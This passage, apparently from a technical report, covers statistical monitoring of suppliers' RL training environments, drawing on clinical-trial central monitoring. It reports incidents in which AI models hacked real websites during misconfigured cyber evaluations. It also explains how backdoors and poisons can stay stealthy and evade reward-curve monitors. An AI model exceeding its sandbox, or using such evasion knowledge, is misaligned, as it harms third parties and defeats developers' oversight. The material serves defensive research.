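e-BH has less power than Benjamini–Hochberg. An environment that reaches the highest Benjamini–Hochberg limit with a score 4.3 standard deviations above normal would need a score of about 4.8 to reach the corresponding e-BH limit, even with an e-value tuned to the exact size of the shift. Reaching that higher score takes roughly a quarter more rollouts. *e-GAI* (2025) adapts LORD and SAFFRON to e-values, for environments that arrive over time.

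None of these methods corrects a bad forecast, which can still make the monitor flag a whole domain.

### Adding up weak evidence from one supplier

Averaging scores across a supplier's environments can reveal a fault that affects all of them but is too small to detect in any one. Suppose the monitor scales its scores so that honest environments average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a flawed grader template raises every score from one supplier by 0.5. At a threshold of 3.09, which gives the 0.1% false-alarm rate, each of these environments has only a 0.5% chance of triggering an alarm. If the supplier provided 100 environments and their scores are independent, the average has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. The supplier's average is then five standard errors above normal, which would happen by chance about once in 3.5 million cases.

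This calculation assumes that honest suppliers would all have the same average if they provided enough environments. In practice their domains, graders and staff differ. If the true averages of honest suppliers vary with a standard deviation $\tau$, the score for a supplier with $n$ environments is

$$z = \frac{\text{average}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n} + \tau^2}}$$

With $\tau = 0.3$ and $n = 100$, the denominator is 0.316 and $z$ falls from 5 to about 1.6. Buying more environments from the same supplier barely helps, because $z$ cannot exceed $0.5/0.3$, or about 1.7.

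| Environments from the supplier | $z$ if honest suppliers are alike | $z$ if they vary by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 1.7 |

Statisticians call this extra variation between problem-free units overdispersion. A monitor that ignores it will flag most large suppliers, since large samples make even harmless differences statistically significant.

The e-values don't solve this problem. Averaging the e-values of a supplier's environments is always valid, but it can't combine many pieces of weak evidence into strong evidence. For a shift of 0.5, the average would be about 1.3, while the product would typically be about 270,000. The product is valid only if each honest environment's e-value has an expected value of at most 1 whatever the others are. Environments that share a supplier's harmless quirks break this condition.

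### Funnel plots and the spread between suppliers

Health services use a similar chart to compare hospitals of very different sizes. Spiegelhalter's *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2004) recommends plotting each institution's result against a measure of its precision, such as the number of patients, and drawing control limits around the target. The limits are wide for small institutions and narrow for large ones, so they form a funnel. For suppliers, the horizontal axis would show the number of environments and the vertical axis the average score.

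With limits at three standard errors and no overdispersion, the funnel narrows from ±0.95 at 10 environments to ±0.30 at 100 and ±0.09 at 1,000. If honest suppliers vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the limits at the same three counts are ±1.31, ±0.95 and ±0.90. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions* explains that the limits of such a funnel tend towards parallel lines as the volume grows.

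Two common methods of widening the limits can flag different suppliers. The multiplicative method widens every limit by the same factor, while the additive method adds the same variance $\tau^2$ to every unit, as in the formula above. Suppose most suppliers provide about 100 environments and $\tau$ is 0.3, which makes their limits about 3.2 times as wide. A supplier with 1,000 environments and an average of 0.5 then scores 5.0 under the multiplicative method and 1.7 under the additive one. A supplier with 10 environments and an average of 1.0 scores 1.0 and 2.3, respectively.

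Spiegelhalter (2005) found the same sensitivity in English hospital trusts, using data on survival after heart bypass surgery, emergency readmissions and teenage pregnancies. The choice of method affected which rating band a trust fell into. He judged both methods workable but the additive one better founded, and the UK's Healthcare Commission adopted it for its star ratings. The additive method also suits suppliers better, because a supplier's house style doesn't disappear when it sells more environments.

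The weak point is the estimate of $\tau$, which is imprecise when there are few suppliers. If 12 suppliers provide 100 environments each and their averages have a variance of 0.10, subtracting the sampling variance of 0.01 leaves 0.09, so $\tau$ is estimated at 0.3. But a 95% confidence interval for $\tau$ runs from about 0.2 to 0.5, so the score of a supplier with an average of 0.5 could be between 0.9 and 2.2. The monitor should also leave out the supplier it is judging when it estimates $\tau$, as with peer groups.

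A developer may be able to estimate $\tau$ from past training runs, using the many batches of environments that reviewers have already checked, although the estimate may not fit a new run because suppliers change staff and methods between runs.

### Shrinking small suppliers towards the average

A league table of raw averages tends to put small suppliers at both ends, because their averages are the noisiest. A hierarchical model corrects for this by treating each supplier's true average as a draw from a common distribution. If that distribution is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the best estimate for a supplier with measured average $y$ is

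$$\mu + B\,(y - \mu), \qquad B = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 1/n}$$

The factor $B$ is close to 1 for a supplier with many environments and close to 0 for one with very few. Suppose $\mu = 0$ and $\tau = 0.3$. A supplier with 2 environments and an average of 1.5 has $B = 0.15$, so its estimate shrinks to 0.23. A supplier with 100 environments and an average of 0.5 has $B = 0.9$ and an estimate of 0.45. The small supplier has the higher raw average, but the large one has the higher estimate after shrinkage.

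The large supplier's estimate is 0.45 with an uncertainty of about 0.09, so the supplier almost certainly differs from the average. Its funnel-plot score of 1.6 is still unremarkable, because honest suppliers often differ that much. A developer trying to improve quality may want to act on the difference, but the funnel-plot score matters more when looking for sabotage.

Shrinkage also makes a malicious new supplier harder to detect. If a supplier has sold only two environments, both poisoned, its estimate will be near the average unless their scores are extreme. The bell curve makes this worse because it assigns almost no probability to very unusual suppliers. A distribution with heavier tails would help because it shrinks extreme averages less. People can also read every environment from a new supplier until it has a longer record, which is practical because there are few such environments.

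### When the supplier is the wrong group

Pooling works best when a fault affects most of a supplier's environments. If one environment in 100 scores 6 and the others are normal, the supplier's average rises by only 0.06 and its pooled score is 0.6. The environment-level test would catch this fault easily, so the monitor needs both tests.

Faults between these extremes are harder to find. Suppose 10 of the 100 environments have scores shifted by 2. The supplier's average rises by 0.2, which gives a pooled score of only 2, or less with overdispersion, and few of the ten would trigger an alarm individually. Counting the environments that score above 2 works slightly better. This supplier would have about seven, while a supplier with no faults would have two or three, and would have seven or more only about 1% of the time. However, each extra kind of test adds false alarms, so its results belong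 in the same false discovery calculation.

Pooling by supplier can also cause a false alarm when a supplier works in a single domain. If the model learns to use spreadsheets, every environment from a spreadsheet specialist may rise by 0.5 together, and the pooled test will flag the specialist. To avoid this, the monitor can estimate separate effects for domain and supplier. If other suppliers' spreadsheet environments rose by 0.45, only 0.05 is attributed to the specialist. This method needs at least two suppliers in the domain.

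The supplier that sells an environment may not have built it. Suppose a subcontractor builds 100 environments with a shared shift of 0.5 and sells 20 to each of five suppliers, each of which delivers 100 environments in total. This raises each supplier's average by 0.1, which gives a pooled score of at most 1. Pooling the subcontractor's 100 environments together gives a score of 5 if honest builders don't differ. To do this, a developer needs records of who built each environment, and ideally of the repository, container image and grader template it started from.

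A supplier that starts trading under a new name loses its record, and shrinkage treats it as a small newcomer. Copies of an environment under different names cause the opposite error, making the evidence look stronger than it is. If a supplier's 100 environments are really ten copies each of ten originals, and the copies behave identically, a pooled score of 5 should be about 1.6. Comparing the environments' files and prompts would reveal many such copies before the monitor computes any scores.

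### One supplier's fault at four developers

In 2026 a mistake involving Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can hack, affected Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. The case concerns evaluation environments rather than training, but it is a well-documented example of one supplier's fault appearing at several customers.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that broke into the real systems of three organisations while working in Irregular's test environments. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In four runs, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website, and Claude attacked the real website. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July.

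Two days later Irregular notified OpenAI, which published its own statement on 4 August (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's models had also worked in an environment with unintended internet access, and one exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents at other developers that used the same testing environment.

Meta announced on 5 August that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. An Irregular spokesperson called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered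 three companies' systems in May, and Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario, whose fictional company name happened to match a real domain, but Anthropic reports that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The open internet connection is therefore a more likely common cause than the name. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later said that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

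The four announcements count as one cluster of incidents, not four independent events. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that four developers separately losing control of their models would show something about what models can do, while one misconfigured environment is a supplier management problem. The shared fault gave the models internet access, but it doesn't explain everything, because Anthropic's later assessment also found recklessness and biased reasoning in how its models used that access.

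Irregular estimates that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a customer with 5,000 simulations would have a 61% chance of seeing no incident, but the chance that four such customers would all see none is 13%. Pooling results across customers therefore makes a rare fault much easier to find. Monitoring scores wouldn't have revealed the incidents, because a change in one run in 10,000 can move a pass rate by at most 0.01 points.

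Customers can't count on hearing about such a fault quickly. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Irregular declined in early August to say whether it had other affected clients. Google's case became public six weeks later, although Irregular says it had told the developers involved in late July.

A commentary in SC Media recommends that suppliers keep a dated record of each run, including the environment version and network settings. It also recommends that contracts require suppliers to notify every customer whose runs used a faulty configuration, even if another customer's test revealed the fault. The same kind of record for training environments would let a developer who discovers an exploitable grader template list every environment that used it, whichever supplier's name is on the environment.

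## What central monitoring of clinical trials offers as a model

Drug companies face a similar problem when they test a medicine. A large trial may enrol patients at hundreds of hospitals and clinics, and the company running it, called the sponsor, relies on staff at each site to treat them and record the results. Sponsors traditionally send people to the sites to compare the trial's records with the hospital's files. *A statistical approach to central monitoring of data quality in clinical trials* (Venet, Doffagne and colleagues, 2012) puts the cost of these visits at up to 30% of the budget of a large global trial. The visits can find copying mistakes, but they may miss an error in the hospital's files, because the trial's records repeat it.

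The Second European Stroke Prevention Study (1989–1995) had an extreme case of fraud. One of its 60 sites enrolled 438 of the 7,040 patients. De Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021) recount in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* that most of the 438 were real patients who never received the trial's medicines. Intensive monitoring and an outside audit failed to settle whether the site was cheating. Blood samples proved that it was, because their drug concentrations did not fit the prescribed doses.

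### From hundreds of tests to one score

Central statistical monitoring looks for such sites in the trial's database. Every site follows the same protocol and fills in the same forms, so data from different sites should look alike, apart from chance and real differences between patients. de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?*, describe the version sold by the software company CluePoints:

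1. The software tests every variable at every site against the whole trial. It runs between one and eight tests per variable, for example on the average, the spread or the number of missing values.
2. It puts the p-values in a table with a row for each site and a column for each test. A site usually has at least 500.
3. It combines each row into a single score.
4. It ranks the sites by score, and the study team investigates those above a threshold.

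The software tests even variables that don't matter to the trial's result, because careless or dishonest staff take less care with them. In an eye-drug trial that Venet and colleagues examined, one site recorded a breathing rate of 16 and a diastolic blood pressure of 80 for the same patient at nine visits in a row. Each reading was plausible, but readings that never change suggest that someone copied them from one visit to the next. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, wrote programs that also look for favoured digits, visits dated on holidays and values too close to the average.

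Like suppliers, sites differ for harmless reasons. Desmet, Venet and colleagues (2014), in *Linear mixed-effects models for central statistical monitoring of multicenter clinical trials*, allow for this by modelling the measurement for patient $j$ at site $i$ as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\gamma_i$ is the site's own deviation, with variance $\sigma_c^2$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the patient's deviation, with variance $\sigma_r^2$. If site $i$ has $N_i$ patients, its average $\bar y_i$ has the score

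$$z_i = \frac{\bar y_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_r^2/N_i}}$$

which the software converts to a p-value. This is the overdispersion formula for suppliers, with $\sigma_c$ in place of $\tau$. In one trial, patients' heights had a mean of 171.35 cm, with standard deviations of 3.55 cm between sites and 9.48 cm between patients. A site whose patients are on average 10 cm taller than the mean then has a p-value of about 0.03 with 10 patients and 0.007 with 100.

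The software estimates $\mu$ and the variances from all the sites, including any bad ones. If a fraction $w$ of equally large sites shares a very large error, their scores approach $\sqrt{(1-w)/w}$, which exceeds the usual cut-off of 1.96 only if $w$ is below about 20.65%. Desmet and colleagues also found that detection collapses at that point. They tried using the median and the median absolute deviation instead. When 30% of observations were bad, these robust estimates detected far more of them, but at 2% they detected almost no more and flagged many more sound observations. Desmet and colleagues therefore kept the ordinary estimates. These suit trials, where a fault usually affects few sites, better than training runs, where one supplier may provide a third of the environments in a domain.

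To combine the p-values, the software takes their weighted geometric mean. Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, a review of 24 papers, give the formula, which for site $i$ with p-values $p_{ij}$ and weights $w_j$ is

$$G_i = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j \ln p_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j}\right)$$

Tests that largely repeat each other get lower weights. In the CluePoints version, the software then uses resampling to estimate $P_i$, an overall p-value for $G_i$, and reports the data inconsistency score

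$$\mathrm{DIS}_i = -\log_{10} P_i$$

The threshold is 1.3, which corresponds to $P_i = 0.05$. CluePoints deliberately makes no correction for the number of sites, so about three of 60 sound sites would cross the threshold by chance.

Combining the tests lets weak evidence add up. Suppose a site has ten independent, equally weighted tests with a p-value of 0.1 each. Together they give an overall p-value of 0.0008 and a score of 3.1. The score is much worse at detecting a single extreme anomaly. If 499 of a site's 500 independent tests look normal and one has a p-value of one in ten billion, the site's score is only about 0.8.

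### Tests on real and planted fabrication

de Viron and colleagues' 2021 study ran the software on the stroke trial's database without telling the analyst where the fraud was or what form it took. It carried out 838 tests for each of the 60 sites and flagged five. The fraudulent site came second, with a score of 4.14. It had reported no minor side effects at all, and its blood pressures and laboratory results varied too little, both between patients and from visit to visit.

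The site with the highest score, 5.0, had no apparent fault, and its patients were older and sicker than those at the other sites. The other three flagged sites scored between 1.46 and 1.55, and the study recommends a closer look at such sites in a live trial.

The researchers then reran the analysis on earlier versions of the database. The fraudulent site would have crossed the threshold by 7 May 1991, when it had supplied about 25% of its eventual data. The trial's team began a detailed statistical assessment of the site in June 1992 and confirmed the fraud a year later. However, the rerun used cleaned data, and errors in a live database would probably have delayed detection.

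In *Central statistical monitoring*, Pogue, Devereaux and colleagues (2013) instead built risk scores from a trial in which 9 of 109 sites had fabricated data. Fronc and colleagues explain that each of their models adds up three risk ratings from 0 to 4. Like a detector trained on known card fraud, such a model may miss fabrication of a different kind.

Because confirmed frauds are rare, *Detection of atypical data in multicenter clinical trials using unsupervised statistical monitoring* (Trotta, Kabeya and colleagues, 2019) tested monitoring software on false data planted in a real Japanese trial on stomach cancer. The researchers varied the share of sites affected, the share of patients altered at each site, and the number and type of altered variables. A team that didn't know which sites were affected then ran the software. Detection worked well when one or a few sites had false data,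 and it improved as the researchers altered more patients and variables. In every scenario, the software correctly cleared more than 93% of the sound sites. Using both the combined score and individual p-values, corrected for multiple testing, generally caught slightly more bad sites than either method alone, but also produced slightly more false flags.

The method can also find shared faults that involve no dishonesty. In an international trial, Desmet and colleagues' test flagged 10 of the 12 sites in a country where a batch of thermometers read too low, and 2 of the other 206 sites. Every reading was within the permitted range, so routine checks had passed them all.

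### What share of flagged sites had a real problem

Few studies follow flagged sites far enough to answer this question. In *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues, 2015), a senior monitor visited 12 sites that the statistics had flagged and 9 comparison sites that had low scores but that local teams had named as potentially problematic. The monitor found problems at 11 of the 12 flagged sites (92%) and at 2 of the 9 others (22%). One flagged site had serious failings, and the other 12 sites with problems had only minor ones, which Knott and colleagues call "sloppy practice".

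| Study | Sites flagged | Sites with a confirmed problem | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knott and colleagues | 12 | 11 | 10 minor, 1 serious |
| Desmet and colleagues (thermometers) | 12 | 10 | Faulty equipment |
| de Viron and colleagues, 2021 | 5 | 1 | Fraud |

So roughly nine in ten flags were right if any fault counts, and one in twelve if only serious failings count. With so few sites, the true rate for any fault could plausibly be as low as 65%. The monitor may also have searched harder at sites already under suspicion, and Knott and colleagues don't report whether the monitor knew which sites the statistics had flagged.

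The largest study, de Viron and colleagues' 2024 analysis, covered 1,111 flagged sites in 159 trials. It measured a different outcome, the change in each site's score from when the study team opened an investigation to when the team closed the last one. The score fell at 83% of sites, and 64% ended below the threshold. A later reanalysis of two older trials without central monitoring found that the score fell at 56% of the 43 sites that would have been flagged.

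A site's extreme score is often partly due to chance, so its next score tends to be less extreme even if nobody acts. The two older trials measure this effect, but they are a small comparison group, and nobody assigned trials to monitoring at random. The final score in the older trials came from the end of the trial, while in the monitored trials it came from when the team judged the problem resolved, which may favour moments when the score happened to be low. Most of the researchers worked for CluePoints. Monitoring probably helped, since 83% is still much higher than 56%, but a falling score shows only that a site's data became more typical, which could also happen if a site that was inventing data began inventing more plausible data.

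The analysis left out flags that teams dismissed without investigation, so the 83% also isn't the share of flags that were correct. At one site in a trial on digestive disease, the software raised 19 signals, and the team dismissed 15 because the patients were unusually ill or because some assessments didn't apply in that country.

The analysis also doesn't show how many problems the software missed. Venet and colleagues cite a British review of 268 problems that site visits had found in an HIV trial in Africa. The central database already showed 28% of them, extra checks could have found another 67%, and only 5% needed a visit. The reviewers already knew what the problems were when they made this judgement, which makes finding them look easier than it would have been.

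### The rules, and what happens after a flag

Regulators judge clinical trials against ICH E6, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, which coordinates drug regulation between countries. The guideline's 2016 revision encouraged central monitoring. The current version, E6(R3), took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025, and the American regulator, the FDA, issued its final guidance that September (Galio, 2026, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*).

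The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) allows sponsors to use central monitoring on its own or to reduce site visits. Sponsors should look for missing data, outliers, an unexpected lack of variability, and trends within and across sites. Central monitors must not be involved in running the trial at the site they monitor. For risks that could undermine the trial, sponsors should set acceptable ranges in advance and check for a systemic cause when results fall outside them.

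After a flag, the study team first looks for a harmless explanation and closes the case if it finds one. Otherwise, it contacts the site. In one skin-disease trial in the 2024 analysis, a site scored 1.45 because it recorded unusually many responses to treatment and unusually little use of the drug. Someone had entered the response data wrongly, and the site corrected the errors. To explain the low drug use, a staff member checked the site's scales and weighing technique before the team discovered that the site had misunderstood the reporting rules.

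Under the guideline, the sponsor should respond in proportion to the problem. If a breach could significantly affect patients or the results, the sponsor should find the root cause, correct it and confirm that the correction worked. The sponsor may also have to report serious breaches to the regulator. If a significant breach continues despite these efforts, the sponsor should consider ending the site's part in the trial. The same applies to service providers, the companies that sponsors hire to do parts of the work. They are the closest equivalent to environment suppliers.

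### Hospital sites and environment suppliers

Suppliers build different tasks, so they have far fewer variables in common than trial sites do. A developer can compare general measurements such as pass rates, learning speed, reward variance, response length and time-outs, but these tend to be correlated. Thirty measurements with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair provide only about as much evidence of a shared shift as two independent ones. Combining them is still worthwhile, but the gain is much smaller than the ten-test example suggests. Harmless flags will probably be more common, because suppliers differ more than hospitals that follow the same protocol. Even in the stroke trial, the site with the highest score had no apparent fault.

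Trials also assign patients to treatments at random, so a sponsor can check whether the treatment groups at each site were alike at the start and whether the treatment had a similar effect across sites. Purchased environments offer no such comparison, but a developer could create one by writing a set of task specifications and assigning them to suppliers at random. Large differences between suppliers' reward curves would then be hard to attribute to the tasks' subject or difficulty. The exercise would cost extra, and suppliers might take more care over those tasks than over the rest.

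A faulty thermometer in a clinical trial reads low from the first patient to the last, and the sponsor's analysis doesn't change patients' temperatures, but pass rates drift as the model learns. Suppliers' environments also train the same model, while hospitals in a trial have separate patients. If the model learns an exploit from one supplier's graders, scores may jump in another supplier's environments with the same weakness, and the monitoring may flag the second supplier.

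A developer can remove the drift by running one saved version of the model on every supplier's environments. Any differences in pass rates then come from the environments or from sampling noise. A trial sponsor can't do this because nobody can treat the same patients again. The comparison requires extra rollouts and can't reveal an exploit that the saved version hasn't learned, so a developer would need to repeat it with later versions.

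Many checks for fabrication work because people are bad at inventing realistic numbers. These checks apply to data that a supplier delivers, such as human ratings, completion times and claimed pass rates, but not to reward curves, because the developer's computers, not the supplier, record the scores as the grader returns them. A developer can also compare a claimed pass rate with its own measurement on the same model.

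Ranking by score is the easiest part to copy, because the order can be useful even if the p-values are badly wrong. Like Knott and colleagues, reviewers should also inspect some environments with low scores, preferably chosen at random. If they find as many faults there as at the top of the list, the ranking isn't working.

It makes sense for a developer to change the trial procedure in one way, by suspending a flagged environment while people investigate. When the sponsor excluded the fraudulent site from the stroke trial, it could recalculate the results from the remaining data, and they barely changed. Removing an environment from a model's training means returning to an earlier saved version and training again. Suspending an environment is also easier than suspending a hospital whose patients are in the middle of treatment.

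Asking for an explanation before accusing anyone is as useful with suppliers as with hospitals, because many oddities turn out to be misunderstandings. In *Flexible outlier detection in multicenter clinical trials*, Rigdon, Saldana and colleagues (2026) have sites verify suspect values, and their program doesn't flag a verified value again. A developer could similarly record the supplier's explanation for each flag, but should also check it and reopen the case if the environment later changes.

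Asking about a fault also warns the person responsible if it was deliberate. Before asking, the developer should save the environment's files, container image and rollouts so that nobody can alter the evidence. In the stroke trial, the investigator was convicted after a long legal case in which the decisive evidence included blood samples from the trial as well as the statistics.

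## Poisons that leave the reward curve unchanged

A poisoned environment stands out on a reward curve only if the poison changes the rewards, and some poisons hardly change them. The fraudulent site in the stroke trial, by contrast, was noticeable because its invented blood pressures varied less than real ones.

### The limit on any test

Let $P$ be the probability distribution of the whole reward record when every environment is honest, and $Q$ the distribution when one of them contains a poison. The record holds every score with its step, task, environment and supplier. Any monitor that reads only this record amounts to a set $A$ of records that raise an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is $P(A)$, and its chance of catching the poison is $Q(A)$. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the two probabilities that any set can produce:

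$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A\, |Q(A) - P(A)|$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same record. The limit follows directly from the definition:

$$Q(A) \le P(A) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

If reward curves have the same distribution with and without the poison, the monitor detects the poison exactly as often as it raises a false alarm, so it does no better than an alarm that goes off at random. CUSUM, peer comparison and pooling by supplier are all ways of choosing $A$, so this limit applies to each.

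*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) uses the same inequality for detectors that inspect training data or trained models. In its version, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least $1 - \mathrm{TV}$, and a likelihood-ratio test reaches that minimum.

Suppose a poison raises an environment's pass rate from 50% to 52%. Over 100 independent rollouts, the total variation distance is about 0.16, so a monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate can catch the poison at most 16.1% of the time. This bound is loose at such a low false-alarm rate, and the best possible test catches the poison only about 0.4% of the time. Over 10,000 rollouts, the distance grows to about 0.95 and the best test catches about 82%. With enough rollouts, a monitor can therefore detect a small change in pass rate, but no number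 of rollouts will reveal a poison that leaves the rate exactly the same.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a lower bound on the number of samples needed to tell two distributions apart, proportional to one over the distance between them for a single sample. For pass rates two percentage points apart, that is about 50 rollouts. This can be enough when the honest pass rate is 0% and the poisoned one is 2%, since 50 rollouts at the poisoned rate would produce about one pass. When the pass rates are near 50%, telling them apart takes thousands of rollouts.

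All these figures assume that the developer knows both pass rates exactly. Pichler and colleagues also studied a detector that is given the exact distribution of clean data but no information about the attacker. If the data can take infinitely many values, any such detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and backdoor. Their theorem rules out a universal detector but not one built for a particular attack, and they point out that such detectors work in some cases. They also found that the published results for almost all defences cover only backdoored models, so the false-alarm rates of these defences on clean models are unknown.

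Other evidence can reveal poisons that the reward record misses. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) compares datasets by the predictions of models trained on them. Its test has a provable bound on missed poisons and raised few false alarms in experiments, but the paper leaves open how much clean data the test needs.

### Poisons that barely touch the rewards

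A behaviour that depends on a rare trigger affects few rollouts. Suppose 1% of an environment's rollouts contain the trigger, and their pass rate falls by 30 percentage points while the model learns the planted behaviour. The environment's overall pass rate then falls by 0.3 points. Near a pass rate of 50%, it takes about 110,000 independent rollouts for a drop that small to reach two standard errors.

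Researchers who design poisoning attacks judge them partly by how little they change ordinary performance. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls a backdoor stealthy if the poisoned policy earns nearly the same expected return on the original task as a policy trained without poison. The attacker builds the simulator in which a robot or game-playing program trains. The simulator receives actions and returns the next state, but the victim computes the rewards elsewhere, so the attacker can neither read nor change them. A developer who writes all its own graders can therefore still buy a poisoned environment. The stealth definition compares finished policies, so a poison could meet it even if the reward curve dipped during training.

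Correct answers can also contain unwanted content. Blagoev and colleagues designed four attacks on shared GRPO training to leave the reward intact, but the honest models' training reward still dropped in two of them, significantly in the attack that spread an untrusted code library and slightly in the one that spread a phrase. All participants answered the same prompts in both attacks, though the researchers had no strong evidence that this caused the drops. The false-arithmetic attack sharply reduced accuracy on held-out problems that naturally require adding 2 and 2. An average over all problems would dilute this reduction.

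Poison present from the first step leaves no change to detect. A forecast fitted to the environment's own past already includes the poison's effect, so the monitor has to rely on peers or on earlier runs. Even those comparisons fail if the poison entered the model before RL began. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned the pretraining text, then trained the models with supervised training, preference training and GRPO. The poisoned models matched clean ones in capability at every stage. On a shell-command benchmark without the trigger, the planted output appeared in 0.0% of answers at every stage after pretraining. All the environments in such a run train the same poisoned model, so comparing suppliers can't locate the source.

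Some graders check the task correctly but ignore harm done along the way. If a grader only runs a project's tests, a model that fixes the bug and also copies a password file gets the same reward as one that only fixes the bug. As long as both approaches pass equally often, the reward curve can't show which one the model uses more often.

The proofs by Moya and colleagues extend to this case if "correct" means both solving the task and doing no harm. They show that no one can tell from a training record alone whether accepted errors exist. Even when a developer knows that some accepted answers are bad, no monitor using only the record can guarantee the right label for any particular answer. No automatic correction based on the record is guaranteed to make bad answers rarer without also making good ones rarer. People can avoid these limits by reading the answers.

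A developer can also test the grader directly. The defence in *Bait* (2026) mixes answers from a deliberately harmful model into each group of rollouts and sends the whole group to the environment for scoring. If the grader gives the harmful answers higher rewards, the training program penalises learning from its scores. Ordinary rollouts may never provide this information. But a grader that ignores harm would give a harmful solution and a harmless one the same score, and treating equal scores as a warning would flag nearly every legitimate grader that only runs tests. If the grader rewards harm only when a trigger is present, the probe must also include the trigger.

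### Two hundred poisoned tasks

The most detailed published curves are in *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, April 2026). The researchers used GRPO to train five models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Mistral with 7 billion and Llama 3 with 8 billion. In separate runs, each model trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming problems, with 8 rollouts per task and five passes through the data. The researchers left the grader unchanged and added 200 poisoned tasks to each run, which taught the model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

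Two hundred tasks make up 2.4% of the mathematics data, 1.5% of the science data and 2.0% of the programming data. The table averages the published results over all 15 combinations of model and subject.

| Measure | Before training | After clean RL | After poisoned RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses with the trigger | 13.9% | 15.3% | 69.0% |
| Safety score without the trigger | 32.9% | 31.0% | 30.8% |
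| Accuracy on the intended subject | 37.4% | 40.7% | 40.9% |

Guo and colleagues write that the trigger raised the harmful-response rate by an average of 73%. In their table, the average rise is 55 percentage points and the largest for any model and subject is 67, so the 73% doesn't match a rise in percentage points. It doesn't match the relative increase either, since the rate rose about fivefold. The 73% may be a level that some models reached, as the final rates ranged from 60.5% to 76.3%.

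The researchers gave each model eight attempts at every request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt was harmful, so the 69% success rate is higher than the rate for a single attempt. It would correspond to about 14% per attempt if all requests were equally likely to succeed, and to a higher average if some were more likely to succeed than others. The paper also reports that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's mean score for harmful behaviour rose from 0.05 to 0.35.

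Poisoned and clean training gave almost the same results when the trigger was absent. The poisoned models were 0.2 points more accurate on average, none was more than 0.4 points worse than its clean counterpart, and their safety scores were 0.2 points lower. A developer who ran standard tests before and after training would have noticed nothing unusual. Planting a similar backdoor in the smallest Qwen model by supervised training on 200 examples lowered its ordinary safety score from 33.6% to 25.5%, which such tests could have caught.

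Guo and colleagues also report no significant deviation during training in overall reward or in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's word choices are. They base this on plotted curves, not a statistical test.

If the pass rate on the poisoned tasks had risen by 50 points, the average over all tasks would have risen by only about one point. A training step with 256 tasks and 8 rollouts each would have a standard error of at least 1.1 points near a pass rate of 50%, so the unchanged overall reward curve is unsurprising. The experiment shows that a dashboard for the whole run can miss this poison, but it doesn't show whether a monitor with separate curves for each task or supplier would also miss it.

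The dilution also gets worse in larger runs. For a fixed number of poisoned tasks, the backdoor was about equally effective with different amounts of clean data. If that holds at a larger scale, 200 poisoned tasks among 100,000 would do similar harm but move the overall average by only a tenth of a point.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their attack needs long instructions in the prompt, which makes the trigger easier to find than the short ones common in supervised attacks, even if the attacker disguises its style. They also acknowledge that the attack is impractical for tasks such as classification or sentiment analysis, and that they have demonstrated only backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. A person or program checking the 200 prompts would be much more likely to find this poison than one checking the overall reward curve.

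### The falling spread on the poisoned tasks

However, the standard deviation of the reward on the poisoned tasks fell during training while harmful behaviour rose. The model can learn from a poisoned task only while some rollouts pass and others fail, and the failures disappear as the model learns to earn the reward consistently.

Reward variance also falls on unpoisoned tasks as the model masters them, because the variance of 0-or-1 rewards depends only on the pass rate, not on what the model has learned.

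For a single task, the variance gives no information beyond the pass rate. It can give more information for a group of tasks whose pass rates move in opposite directions. If 50 tasks go from 50% to 90% and another 50 go from 50% to 10%, the average pass rate stays at 50% while the average variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

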